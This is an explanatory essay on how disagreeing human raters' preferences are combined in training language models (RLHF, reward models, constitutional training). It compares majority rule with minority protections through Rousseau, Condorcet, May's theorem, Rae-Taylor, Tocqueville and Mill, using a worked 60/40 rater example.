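# Aggregating Diverse Human Preferences for AI Training: Majority Rule and the Protection of Minorities

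## How many people's judgements become one trained model

Preference aggregation in AI training means combining many people's judgements about a model's outputs into one signal that the model learns from. These people often disagree, and a developer who wants a single model has to settle the disagreement. Any procedure for doing so, whether a vote, an average or a fitted formula, is an aggregation rule. Social choice theory is the study of such rules for elections and committees. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers of language models face the same problems and should draw on the same theory.

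A large language model generates text by predicting what comes next in a passage. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. After this training, the model can continue a document fluently but does not reliably follow instructions or avoid harmful output. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements of what it produces, most commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

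### From comparisons to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of its earlier model GPT-3, shows how the procedure works. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began by hiring about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a set of prompts. Training GPT-3 on these answers gave the team a starting model. They then sampled between four and nine responses to each of a larger set of prompts, and a contractor ranked the responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so one sitting yields many comparisons. (A comparison is one person's choice of the better of two responses to the same prompt. The literature calls the people who make these choices raters, annotators or labelers.)

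The next step turns comparisons into numbers. The team trained a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Since raters give choices and not scores, the training needs a formula that links the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Here r(y) is the score of response y, and P is the chance that a rater prefers y to y′. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns the highest possible probability to the choices raters made. If raters picked y over y′ in 75 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting lead for that pair alone is about 1.1 points, because that lead gives a chance of 75%.

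*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) sets out the formula's assumptions. Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding ten points to every response's score changes nothing. Preferences must also be transitive, meaning that if y usually beats y′ and y′ usually beats y″, then y usually beats y″. Human choices sometimes violate each of these conditions. The formula also uses one scoring function r for everybody, with no term for who the rater is.

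In the last step the language model itself (the "policy") learns to produce responses that score well. Without a restraint, training would drive it towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model from the first step. Training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

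where x is the prompt, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two models' probabilities lie, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution: the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

The size of β matters a lot for anyone on the losing side of a disagreement. With β at 1, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by about 1.6. With β at 0.1, the same lead multiplies them by about 148. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that small errors in combining people's judgements can thus become large differences in what the model writes. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, does without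 the separate reward model, but it derives its training objective from the same Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions.

### Written principles in place of raters

Constitutional training replaces many of the human comparisons with written rules. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, using 16 principles about harmlessness. In the first stage, a model responded to a prompt meant to elicit harm, criticised its response using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The team then trained a model on the rewritten responses. In the second stage, a model indicated which of two responses better fitted a randomly drawn principle. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm, which the team mixed with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness before training a reward model and a policy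 much as in RLHF. Anthropic still uses a constitution, which is now a far more central document, and Claude uses it to generate training conversations and rank possible responses.

### Three places where judgements meet

Developers first combine judgements at the level of the single item. When several raters compare the same pair of responses, developers commonly keep only the majority's choice. If three raters prefer y and one prefers y′, the dataset records y as the better response, and the fourth rater's view is not used in training. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes this as standard practice. Developers sometimes go further and discard the whole item. The published version of HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five raters scored each response, leaves out samples with high disagreement. For InstructGPT, a single contractor labelled most of the comparisons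 for reasons of cost, so OpenAI had few votes to combine at this stage.

Fitting the reward model combines judgements again, this time across the whole dataset. Training pools the comparisons without regard to who made them and fits one set of scores to them all as closely as possible. When raters disagree, the scores have to resolve the conflict, even though no one votes and engineers usually think of the step as estimation. Conitzer and colleagues call the result a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Under ideal conditions, it matches the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. A rater who labels more prompts has more influence on the scores, so the weights also depend partly on how the labelling work happened to be divided. Ouyang and colleagues doubted that the average labeler is always the right target. They suggested that developers might want to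 give a minority group's labelers more weight for text that disproportionately affects that group.

Reward models also differ from elections in how many of the options people see. Voters usually choose among a few candidates they all know about, whereas each rater sees a tiny sample of the possible responses, and most responses are never rated. Dai and Fleisig (2024) observe in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that the reward model therefore has to both extend known preferences to new text and combine the preferences of different people. They say researchers have worked almost exclusively on the first task. That focus makes sense as long as raters do not meaningfully disagree.

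In constitutional training, much of the combining of people's judgements happens when someone chooses the principles. A model may apply the same principle to thousands of pairs of responses, so the decision to include or omit it settles disagreements that people would otherwise have expressed pair by pair. Bai and colleagues said they chose their principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research purposes, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work. Anthropic later tried a version of this with members of the public.

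### The homogeneity assumption

How much these choices matter depends on how alike the raters are. The homogeneity assumption is that raters share one underlying preference, or that each item has one correct answer, so disagreement is error. Heterogeneous preferences differ between people for lasting reasons. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes homogeneity because its term r has no index for the individual rater. Halpern and colleagues conclude that this makes raters interchangeable, so two conflicting judgements are treated as noisy readings of the same quantity.

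Different groups of raters could produce the same 75 choices out of 100. Every rater may lean towards y and pick it three times in four, choosing y′ only through inattention, or 75 people may pick y every time and 25 may pick y′ every time. The best-fitting lead is 1.1 points in both cases, but in the second case a model that always produces y disappoints the same quarter of people every time. Raheja and Pochhi report that, more generally, no finite dataset containing only pairwise choices can identify the hidden types of rater behind them, and that developers would need rankings of three or more responses.

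A common refinement gives each rater a separate "rationality" parameter, so that careful raters count as more reliable than careless ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats this as useful but limited, since it reduces all the differences between people to a single number. A low value describes someone who picks almost at random, so it cannot represent someone who reliably wants the opposite of what the others want.

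Some evidence supports the assumption. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, slightly below the 72.4% for the groups they had learned from. But the labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the team had selected them partly for how well they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. A pool chosen this way should look more homogeneous than the general public. Even so, any two of these labelers agreed only about 73% of the time.

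### Error, ambiguity and differing values

That remaining disagreement could have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

Raters make mistakes when they get tired, misread, or rush to finish the job. *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of the field by Xu and Jurgens (2026), cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Collecting more labels and taking the majority will cancel out these mistakes if they are independent and fall equally on both sides, but they may not. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two feedback datasets and found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.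 A majority vote over labels like these would partly reflect the habits of people who had no settled view.

Other disagreements arise because the prompt is ambiguous. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database software). One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Two raters with identical tastes could disagree about which is better because they guessed differently at what the user wanted. More votes would show which guess is more popular, but a clearer prompt, or a model that asks what the user means, would resolve the ambiguity.

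The third kind of disagreement persists even when raters pay attention and read the prompt in the same way. Some of these differences are matters of taste, such as how long an answer should be. Others involve moral or political outlook. Xu and Jurgens cite findings that political and racial attitudes correlate with judgements of whether a text is toxic, including text in African American English, and that moral values shape judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. They also warn against reading too much into group membership, since demographic traits do not consistently explain how people label on less socially charged tasks. Adding raters only measures the split more precisely, so somebody still has to decide how much each side should count.

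Zhang and colleagues tried to estimate how common the different causes are. They went back to the individual labels behind HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and found diverging preferences in 24% and 39% of pairs respectively. They then sorted samples of these pairs by hand, allowing more than one cause per pair:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
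|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response, missed or weighed differently | 14% | 24% |

The shares are rough, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other in their coding. Still, they are evidence that disagreement is not mostly carelessness. They are weaker evidence about conflicts of value, because the prompts came largely from ordinary user requests and much of what divided the raters was style. They also don't contradict Ghafouri and colleagues, who studied whether individual raters give stable answers, especially on questions of value, rather than why raters differ from each other.

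Developers could separate the causes of disagreement, at least in part, by asking several raters to compare the same pair of responses twice. A rater who changes their answer probably made a mistake or has no firm view. Raters who each give the same answer both times but disagree with one another have either read the prompt differently or want different things. Developers can't make either check with a dataset that has only one label per comparison.

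### The 60/40 example

The following small example leaves out errors and ambiguities so that aggregation rules can be compared on the same numbers. One hundred raters consider three responses to a user's request for a joke about religion: a blunt joke (a), a gentle joke (b) and a polite refusal (c). Sixty raters like the blunt joke best, like the gentle one nearly as much and see no value in a refusal. The other forty like the gentle joke best, would accept a refusal and cannot stand the blunt joke. The table shows how much raters in each group value each response, as a utility from 0 to 1.

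| | a | b | c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 raters | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | a, b, c |
| 40 raters | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | b, c, a |
| Mean over all 100 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.16 | |

If every rater compares every pair and answers truthfully, a beats b by 60 to 40, a beats c by 60 to 40, and b beats c by 100 to 0. Comparing the means requires the substantial assumption that satisfaction can be compared between people, so that one person's 0.8 is worth the same as another's. In practice developers see only the comparisons, not the utilities. The comparisons don't show that a rater who prefers a would lose only 0.2 by getting b, while a rater who prefers b would lose a full point by getting a.

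## The case for majority rule and the likeness it assumes among voters

If the 100 raters in the 60/40 example vote between the blunt joke and the gentle one, the blunt joke wins by 20 votes. The 40 who lost can reasonably ask why the other 60 should decide for them. The French Enlightenment writers Jean-Jacques Rousseau and the Marquis de Condorcet answered that a majority tends to be right about something that all the voters share. Two twentieth-century results, one by Kenneth May and one by Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor, support majority rule without assuming that there is a right answer. Each argument depends on voters being alike in some way and loses its force where they are not.

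### Rousseau on the general will

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau starts from the premise that majorities have no natural authority. He asks in Book I what gives a hundred people who want a master the right to choose for ten who do not. He answers that majority voting is a convention, which binds the people who accept it, and that everyone must at some point have agreed to let majorities decide.

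In *Voting*, a chapter of Book IV, Rousseau calls this founding agreement the only law that needs everyone's consent. If some people refuse it, it still binds the others, and those who refuse are "foreigners among citizens". Once the state exists, he counts living in its territory as consent, and the majority's vote binds everyone.

This explains why the outvoted must obey. Rousseau also wanted to show that they remain free, so he appealed to the general will, which is what citizens want when they consider only their common interest. He distinguished it from the will of all, the sum of what individuals want for themselves. He argued that an assembly voting on a law asks citizens whether the proposal agrees with the general will, not whether they like it. Each vote is then an opinion on a question that has an answer, and the count reveals it. A citizen who loses the vote learns that he was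 mistaken about the general will. Since the general will is also his own will, a victory for his side would have given him the opposite of what he wanted, and he would not have been free.

In Book II of *The Social Contract*, Rousseau suggested that citizens' private interests pull in different directions and largely cancel out, leaving the general will. Suppose a village votes on repairing a road. People who live beside the road overrate the benefits, and people who live far away underrate them. If these biases are small, numerous and opposed, the vote mostly reflects everyone's shared interest in a usable road.

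Factions disrupt this cancelling. Rousseau wrote that when citizens form blocs, there are only as many votes as there are blocs. Each bloc's will is general for its own members but particular in relation to the state. If one bloc grows large enough to outvote the rest, there is no longer a general will, and the opinion that prevails is merely private. He thought a state should have no blocs or, failing that, many of roughly equal size.

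He also did not think a bare majority was always enough. *Voting* gives two rules for setting the threshold: more serious questions should require a result closer to unanimity, and more urgent ones may be decided by a smaller margin. When an assembly has to decide at once, a majority of one vote should be enough.

The argument requires a particular kind of society. Estlund, Waldron and colleagues (1989), in *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest*, cite the political theorist Brian Barry's list of Rousseau's requirements: a small state, rough economic equality, and political virtue reinforced by a civil religion. The question must also affect every citizen, because the general will does not operate on matters that affect only some. W. T. Jones, in *Rousseau's General Will, The Pareto Principle, and the Problem of Consent*, concluded that Rousseau's account of consent works only in small,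 homogeneous societies.

Rousseau discussed ancient Rome as a society that lacked this unity. Its patricians (the hereditary upper class) and plebeians (the common people) quarrelled constantly even in the republic's best days, which seems to count against his claim that healthy states are close to unanimous. He replied that Rome was "two States in one", and that each class on its own had a single will. This reply protects his theory, but it concedes that where two groups have lasting and opposed interests, a majority of the combined population does not reveal a will that both groups share, so the vote does not show that the outvoted group is mistaken. He makes the same point in general terms when he says that once the majority no longer has the qualities of the general will, there is no liberty whichever side a person takes.

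### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet, a mathematician, gave the claim that majorities tend to be right a precise form in 1785. His theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one correct and one incorrect, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states his assumptions about the voters as follows:

- **Competence:** each voter has the same probability p of being correct, and p is greater than one half.
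- **Independence:** whether one voter is correct has no bearing on the probability that another is.

For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is correct is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n voters are correct. According to the theorem, P(n) rises towards 1 as n grows. Each vote is like a toss of a coin weighted towards the correct answer. The majority of three tosses can easily be wrong, but the majority of a thousand is almost always right.

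If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. That probability rises to about 0.75 with 11 voters and about 0.98 with 101. People only slightly better than chance can thus form a very reliable group, provided the assumptions hold.

When voters are more likely to be wrong than right, majority voting makes the group even less accurate than its members. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic gives a majority vote among 101 people a 2% chance of being right. Condorcet knew this, and he wrote that a voter who does worse than a coin toss must be prejudiced. He also thought very large assemblies would contain many prejudiced people, so adding voters might lower the average accuracy that the theorem depends on.

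A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other, but their votes may still not be independent if they heard the same misleading witness or read the same newspaper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes and notes that they usually make voters right or wrong together.

Suppose three-quarters of the questions are clear and the rest are misleading. Each voter is right 70% of the time on the clear questions and 30% of the time on the misleading ones, so average accuracy is still 60%. With many voters, the majority will get nearly all the clear questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%, however many people vote. The table compares the three cases.

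| Voters | Accuracy 0.6, independent errors | Average accuracy 0.6, shared causes of error | Accuracy 0.4, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

Larger groups still do better than smaller ones in the middle column. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, only this weaker conclusion is defensible: large groups can be more reliable than small ones but never infallible, because no group can do better than the evidence its members share.

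If the assumptions about competence or independence are wrong, a majority's reliability changes, but if voters have different right answers, the theorem does not apply at all. *Jury Theorems*, a handbook chapter by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. In the 60/40 example, no response is correct for all 100 raters, and nobody has made an error that more votes could cancel out.

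As in the earlier case of 75 choices out of 100, the same count can mean different things for the minority, depending on whether one answer is right for all voters. Suppose 100 independent voters, each 60% accurate, judge a question with one right answer, and the two possible answers were equally likely beforehand. If 60 choose the first answer and 40 the second, the odds that the first is correct are 1.5 to the 20th power, or about 3,300 to 1, so the minority has good reason to change its mind. If the same votes express opposed tastes, they are evidence only of which taste is more common, which gives the minority no reason to adopt it.

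Some later theorems allow each voter their own right answer, such as the option that best serves that voter's interests. A majority vote then tends to find the option that is right for most voters. If each rater in the example misjudged their own preference one time in ten, the blunt joke would still win about 99% of the time. But this defines the collectively correct choice as whatever suits the larger group, which the other 40 raters dispute.

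### Reading Rousseau through Condorcet

In Rousseau's account, an outvoted citizen concludes that he was mistaken, and a juror who accepted Condorcet's model might reason in much the same way. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, argued that Rousseau's and Condorcet's theories share a structure. On their reading, Rousseau held that there is a common good, that citizens sometimes misjudge it, and that the assembly's vote is the most reliable guide to it when citizens sincerely try to identify it. Condorcet's model shares these assumptions and explains why the vote should be reliable.

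This reading makes sense of Rousseau's thresholds. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority with a one-vote lead has a 40% chance of being wrong, no matter how many people vote. With a ten-vote lead, the chance is under 2%. It is therefore sensible to require a larger lead on grave questions and to accept a smaller one when there is no time to collect more evidence.

It also suggests that factions do harm because people who vote as a bloc reduce the effective number of voters. Grofman and Feld's 1989 rejoinder to their critics gives the example of a group of nine, each 60% accurate. Voting separately, they reach the right answer 73.3% of the time. If five of them first take a majority vote among themselves and then all vote the same way, the other four no longer affect the result and accuracy falls to 68.3%. If a smaller clique controls the five in the same way, and a still smaller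 one controls the clique, the whole group may be no more accurate than a single member.

The philosopher David Estlund accepted that Rousseau saw votes as opinions about a matter of fact, but thought this account of factions missed Rousseau's main worry, which is that their members answer the wrong question. The assembly asks what is good for everyone, and they reply with what is good for their faction. Rousseau likewise complains that a man who sells his vote has changed the question. Pooling votes cannot bring anyone closer to the truth if the votes answer different questions. Rousseau does say that factions reduce the number of votes, but he also describes a faction's will as general only for its members, which supports Estlund's reading.

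A developer can ask raters which response they personally prefer or which would best serve all users. The second question asks for something closer to Rousseau's judgement. Treating answers to the first as if they were opinions about the common good repeats the confusion Estlund describes.

Grofman and Feld's reading requires Rousseau to have believed that ordinary citizens are right more often than not, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron found little sign that he did. Rousseau wrote that the people always will the good but do not always see it, and he looked to an almost superhuman lawgiver to set up their institutions. As remedies, Condorcet suggested limiting popular votes to matters on which direct personal interest can enlighten everybody, or having a large assembly choose a smaller and better-informed one.

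Waldron's preferred remedy was discussion. Grofman and Feld had described voters who form their opinions without group debate, but Waldron thought independence did not require this. A voter persuaded by a good argument still exercises her own judgement, whereas one who just copies her neighbour adds no judgement of her own to the count. Estlund agreed that the danger is deference, not communication. Both were right that debate can raise accuracy, but according to later work on common causes, people who have heard the same arguments are more likely to make the same mistakes, even if no one copies anyone else. Debate can therefore make each voter more accurate while making the voters' errors less independent.

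A more basic objection is that the majority may create the general will instead of discovering it, as Wyckoff (2011) argued in *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. If the majority's decision is the general will by definition, it has no independent standard to meet, and the jury theorem has no role. Some of Rousseau's language supports this view, but he also allowed that the majority can lose the qualities of the general will, which is hard to reconcile with the majority defining it.

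Condorcet probably did not inspire Rousseau. Estlund pointed out that *The Social Contract* appeared 23 years before Condorcet's theorem, and three years before Condorcet became associated with d'Alembert, the mutual friend who might have passed his ideas on to Rousseau. It is more likely that Rousseau influenced Condorcet.

Estlund also doubted that treating votes as judgements avoids the problems of combining rankings of three or more options. If the common interest is made up of individual interests, those interests may conflict so much that there is no common interest. Grofman and Feld replied that if voters are judging by a shared standard, even imperfectly, their votes should show a recognisable pattern. The further apart two options are on that standard, the larger the majority for the better one should be.

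The 60/40 example does not fit this pattern. The blunt joke beats the gentle joke, so if raters shared one standard, it should beat the refusal by at least as much as the gentle joke does. Instead, the blunt joke beats the refusal 60 to 40, while the gentle joke beats it 100 to 0. Random error around one shared ranking would be very unlikely to produce these counts. Votes on three options can therefore sometimes reveal a conflict of preferences that a vote on two would hide, though they do not show which raters belong to which group.

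By the end of the exchange, the two sides were close to agreement. Grofman and Feld called it absurd to claim that citizens' interests never conflict, and accepted that a search for the general will requires at least some shared values. Their case for letting majorities judge the common good is reasonable when voters share those values, but it doesn't help resolve conflicts when they don't.

### May's theorem

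Conflicts of that sort still need settling, and May's theorem offers a reason to settle them by majority vote. Kenneth May, an American mathematician, proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. Each voter votes for x, votes for y or abstains, and the rule returns x, y or a tie. The conditions are:

- **Decisiveness:** the rule gives exactly one of those results for every possible set of votes.
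- **Anonymity:** if two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every vote for x becomes a vote for y and the reverse, the result also reverses.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if x is winning or tied, and one voter moves towards x while nobody else changes, x wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option matters. Suppose x and y have the same number of votes. Swapping x and y on every ballot leaves the totals unchanged, so the result must stay the same, but neutrality requires it to reverse, so the result must be a tie. Now let one person who abstained vote for x. Positive responsiveness breaks the tie in favour of x, and each further vote for x keeps it ahead. By the same reasoning, y wins whenever it has more votes, so the rule must be majority rule.

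Other familiar rules break at least one of May's conditions. Giving some people two votes violates anonymity. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the law violates neutrality, because it favours the existing law over the proposal. Rousseau's higher thresholds for grave matters do the same, so anyone who accepts them must reject neutrality. A rule that declares a tie unless one side reaches two thirds treats both options alike but violates positive responsiveness, because one extra vote often doesn't break the tie. *What's So Good About Majority Rule?*, a university textbook chapter on two-candidate elections, compares majority rule with such alternatives, called quota systems.

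The theorem does not require a common good, or competent or sincere voters. Someone who dislikes majority rule has to say which of its conditions to give up, and each of them looks plainly fair. But a ballot, like a rater's comparison, does not record how much the choice matters to the person making it, which Tocqueville and Mill would each have reason to worry about. The anonymity condition gives every ballot the same weight, which is clearly fair when voters have about equally much at stake, but more doubtful when one side would barely notice losing.

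The theorem also covers only two options. With three, a majority can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, so head-to-head votes produce no overall winner. The theorem is also limited to a single decision. Anonymity prevents the rule from treating voters differently because of who they are, so it cannot favour 40 people for having lost the previous nine votes.

### The chance of getting one's way

The political scientist Rae imagined a person helping to choose a voting rule before knowing what questions will come up or which side he will be on. This person wants the rule that will most often give him his way, either by passing proposals he likes or by blocking those he dislikes. Rae argued in 1969 that he should choose majority rule, and Taylor (1969) supplied a mathematical proof in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*.

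Whenever a group divides over a question, majority rule satisfies the larger side, so no other rule satisfies more people. Over many questions, it therefore satisfies the highest average share of people. If a person has the same chance of winning as everyone else, as though he were equally likely to be any member of the group, his chance of getting his way equals that average share.

When everyone independently favours or opposes each proposal with a probability of one half, an odd number n of voters gives each of them a chance of

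1/2 + 1/2 · C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) / 2^(n − 1)

The last fraction is the probability that the other voters tie, in which case the remaining voter decides. When they do not tie, that voter agrees with the winning side half the time. With three voters, each has a 75% chance of getting their way under majority rule. If change required all three to agree, the chance would be 62.5%, because one opponent could block a proposal the other two wanted. With 101 voters, majority rule gives each voter a chance of about 54%. It is still the best available rule, but its advantage over a coin toss is small when the group is large and opinions are evenly divided.

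Rae's argument depends heavily on people changing sides. Suppose 100 people vote on ten questions and divide 60 to 40 every time. If the 60 are chosen at random each time, each person wins six votes out of ten on average, and the probability that a given person loses all ten is about 1 in 10,000. If the same 60 people always vote together, they win all ten votes and the other 40 win none. The average win rate is 60% in both cases. A group that loses repeatedly because the same people keep voting together is called a persistent minority. Its members would have little reason to accept the argument once they knew which side they were on.

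Rae's person also counts every victory equally. In the 60/40 example, choosing the blunt joke satisfies more people, even though the 40 lose far more than the 60 gain. Turnout can correct for such differences under some conditions. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* proves that majority rule maximises total welfare in large elections when voting is voluntary and takes time or effort, because people who care more are more willing to vote. Raters who are paid to judge every pair they receive have no comparable way to show how much they care, so this defence does not apply to ordinary preference data.

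### The four arguments compared

Rousseau's and Condorcet's arguments assume that the same answer is correct for every voter. May's and Rae's arguments don't need this assumption, but they are persuasive only when voters have similar stakes and take turns losing. The last column of the table applies each argument to the vote between the blunt joke and the gentle one.

| Argument | What majority rule achieves | What it assumes about voters | In the 60/40 example |
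|---|---|---|---|
| Rousseau's general will | Reveals what all citizens want for their common good | They agreed to be bound, share a common interest and vote on that interest, without factions | Fails: the raters voted on their own tastes, so the 40 were not mistaken |
| Condorcet's jury theorem | Finds the correct one of two answers | They have the same correct answer, are right more often than not and err independently | Does not apply: the two groups have different best answers |
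| May's theorem | Treats voters equally and options equally | No shared answer, but equal weight for each vote is fair only if stakes are similar | Selects the blunt joke, ignoring how much each side cares |
| The Rae-Taylor result | Gives a person the best chance of being on the winning side | Anyone is as likely as anyone else to be in the majority, and each win matters equally | Satisfies 60 of 100 people, but the same 40 lose every time if the division persists |

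## Tocqueville, Mill and the ways to protect a minority

Majority rule is hardest to justify to people who lose one vote after another. Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who toured the United States in 1831, and the English philosopher John Stuart Mill both thought a secure majority could be as oppressive as a king. Both still wanted majorities to govern, so they looked for ways to limit a majority's power over everyone else. Modern constitutions contain versions of their remedies, and some AI training methods resemble them.

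### Tocqueville on the power of the majority

Tocqueville (1835), in *Unlimited Power of the Majority in the United States, and Its Consequences*, a chapter of *Democracy in America*, accepted that all political authority comes from the will of the majority. But he called it an "impious and detestable maxim" that a people may do anything it likes. He reconciled the two views by comparing a nation to a jury, which applies the law of the society it represents and cannot override that law. A nation likewise applies justice, which Tocqueville regarded as a law made by the majority of mankind. A person who refuses to obey an unjust law can therefore accept the majority's general right to command and still appeal to this higher law.

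That argument depends on an agreed standard of justice, and people who disagree about a law often disagree about whether it is just. Tocqueville's other argument avoids this problem. He wrote that a majority is in effect a single individual, whose opinions and interests often conflict with those of another individual, the minority. If we accept that one man with absolute power may abuse it, we should accept that a majority may too, because people don't change their characters by joining together.

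Tocqueville wanted obstacles that would slow the majority down and give it time to cool. He did not want to balance it against an equal power, because he thought one power always ends up on top. He found few such obstacles in the American state governments. Voters chose legislators directly for short terms and sometimes made them pledge to vote a particular way. Legislatures could change judges' pay every year, and in some states voters elected the judges. A citizen with a grievance against the majority could turn to public opinion, the legislature, the executive or a jury, but would meet the same majority each time.

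Tocqueville gave two examples of majority tyranny. In Baltimore during the War of 1812, a mob attacked the offices of a newspaper that opposed the war. The militia ignored a call to turn out, so the authorities put the editors in prison for their own safety. The mob broke in and killed one of them, and a jury acquitted the attackers. In Pennsylvania, free Black men had a legal right to vote but stayed away from the polls for fear of violence, and the magistrates could not protect them. Tocqueville asked the Pennsylvanian who told him this whether the majority claimed the right to break the laws as well as to make them. He thought that no law reliably prevented such tyranny, though he did not think it was frequent.

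Tocqueville thought the majority's power over opinion was nearly as great as its authority in government, and greater than any king's. A king can control what people do, but forbidden ideas still circulate at his court. In America, Tocqueville thought, people debated a question only until the majority had made up its mind. A writer who kept dissenting after that was safe from prison and death, but he lost his friends and any hope of office. Those who agreed with him kept quiet, and eventually he did too. Tocqueville offered America's lack of great writers as proof, but Hawthorne, Melville and Thoreau all published their best-known books within the next twenty years. Still, if he was even partly right about the pressure to conform, a vote may understate the size of a minority, since some of its members will have stopped admitting what they think.

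He also explained that Americans who lost votes respected the majority's rights because every party hoped to be the majority one day. Rae's defence of majority rule depends on the same expectation. Tocqueville saw that some groups cannot expect this. An aristocracy defending its privileges, for instance, cannot win over the majority without giving them up. He thought the United States had no permanent conflict of this kind, because settlers of equal rank had founded it. His own story about Pennsylvania suggests otherwise, and slavery was a far larger exception.

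### What held American majorities back

In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville asked why American majorities did less harm than their power allowed. He answered partly that the country had centralised government without centralised administration. A majority could pass a general law, but it relied on townships and counties to carry it out, and it often had little control over them. He called these local bodies "concealed break-waters" against popular passion.

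Lawyers were another restraint on the majority. Their training gave them a taste for order, formality and precedent, and some contempt for the judgement of the crowd. Tocqueville called them the American aristocracy. They filled the legislatures and the courts, and judges could refuse to apply laws that violated the constitution.

The jury is on this list even though it puts ordinary citizens in charge of punishment. Tocqueville valued it mainly as a school, where jurors learned to weigh evidence and to judge others as they would wish to be judged. In civil cases, they depended on the judge to explain the law. *Democracy’s “Free School”*, a study of Tocqueville and the jurist Francis Lieber, concludes that Tocqueville saw juries as supporting the power of judges, including their power to resist the majority.

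All of these restraints can fail. Local officials who can decline to enforce an oppressive law can also decline to enforce a protective one, as happened at the Pennsylvania polls. Tocqueville admitted that lawyers fear arbitrary power more than tyranny and will accept a loss of liberty if the legislature imposes it. A jury acquitted the Baltimore killers. Delay and legal formalities help most against a majority's sudden rage, which may pass, and much less against a settled prejudice that officials, judges and jurors share.

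### Mill on social pressure and coercion

Mill had read Tocqueville closely and took up both of his worries. In *On Liberty* (1859), he objected to the phrase "self-government" because the people who exercise power are not always the people who live under it, so in practice each person is governed by all the rest. He argued that the "will of the people" means the will of the most numerous or the most active part, which may want to oppress another part.

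A majority can oppress a minority by means other than public officials. Mill thought that social disapproval could be worse than many kinds of political oppression, because it reaches further into daily life and is harder to escape. He blamed this partly on people's habit of treating their own tastes as rules for everybody. If a person's only reason for a rule is that others feel the same way, Mill wrote, it is still just "many people's liking instead of one". Condorcet's argument for trusting large numbers does not apply to likings of this kind.

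Mill thought religious freedom was the one area where people had resisted this habit on principle. It began when rival churches fought to a standstill, and believers who saw they would never become the majority had to ask for permission to differ. Mill wanted to extend that permission well beyond religion. He proposed a general rule, now known as the harm principle, that society may use force or the pressure of opinion against an adult only to prevent harm to other people. It may try to persuade him, but his own good is not a sufficient reason to compel him.

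Under Mill's harm principle, some questions are not for the majority to decide, however large it is. In the 60/40 example, the principle supports letting each user choose which joke to read in private. It gives less guidance on which joke a model should tell an audience containing both groups, because someone then has to decide whether offence counts as harm.

Mill excluded children from this liberty, along with whole peoples he called "barbarians". He considered despotism a legitimate way to govern those peoples if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it. He had spent his career at the East India Company, which governed much of India on similar grounds.

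### Seats for the outvoted

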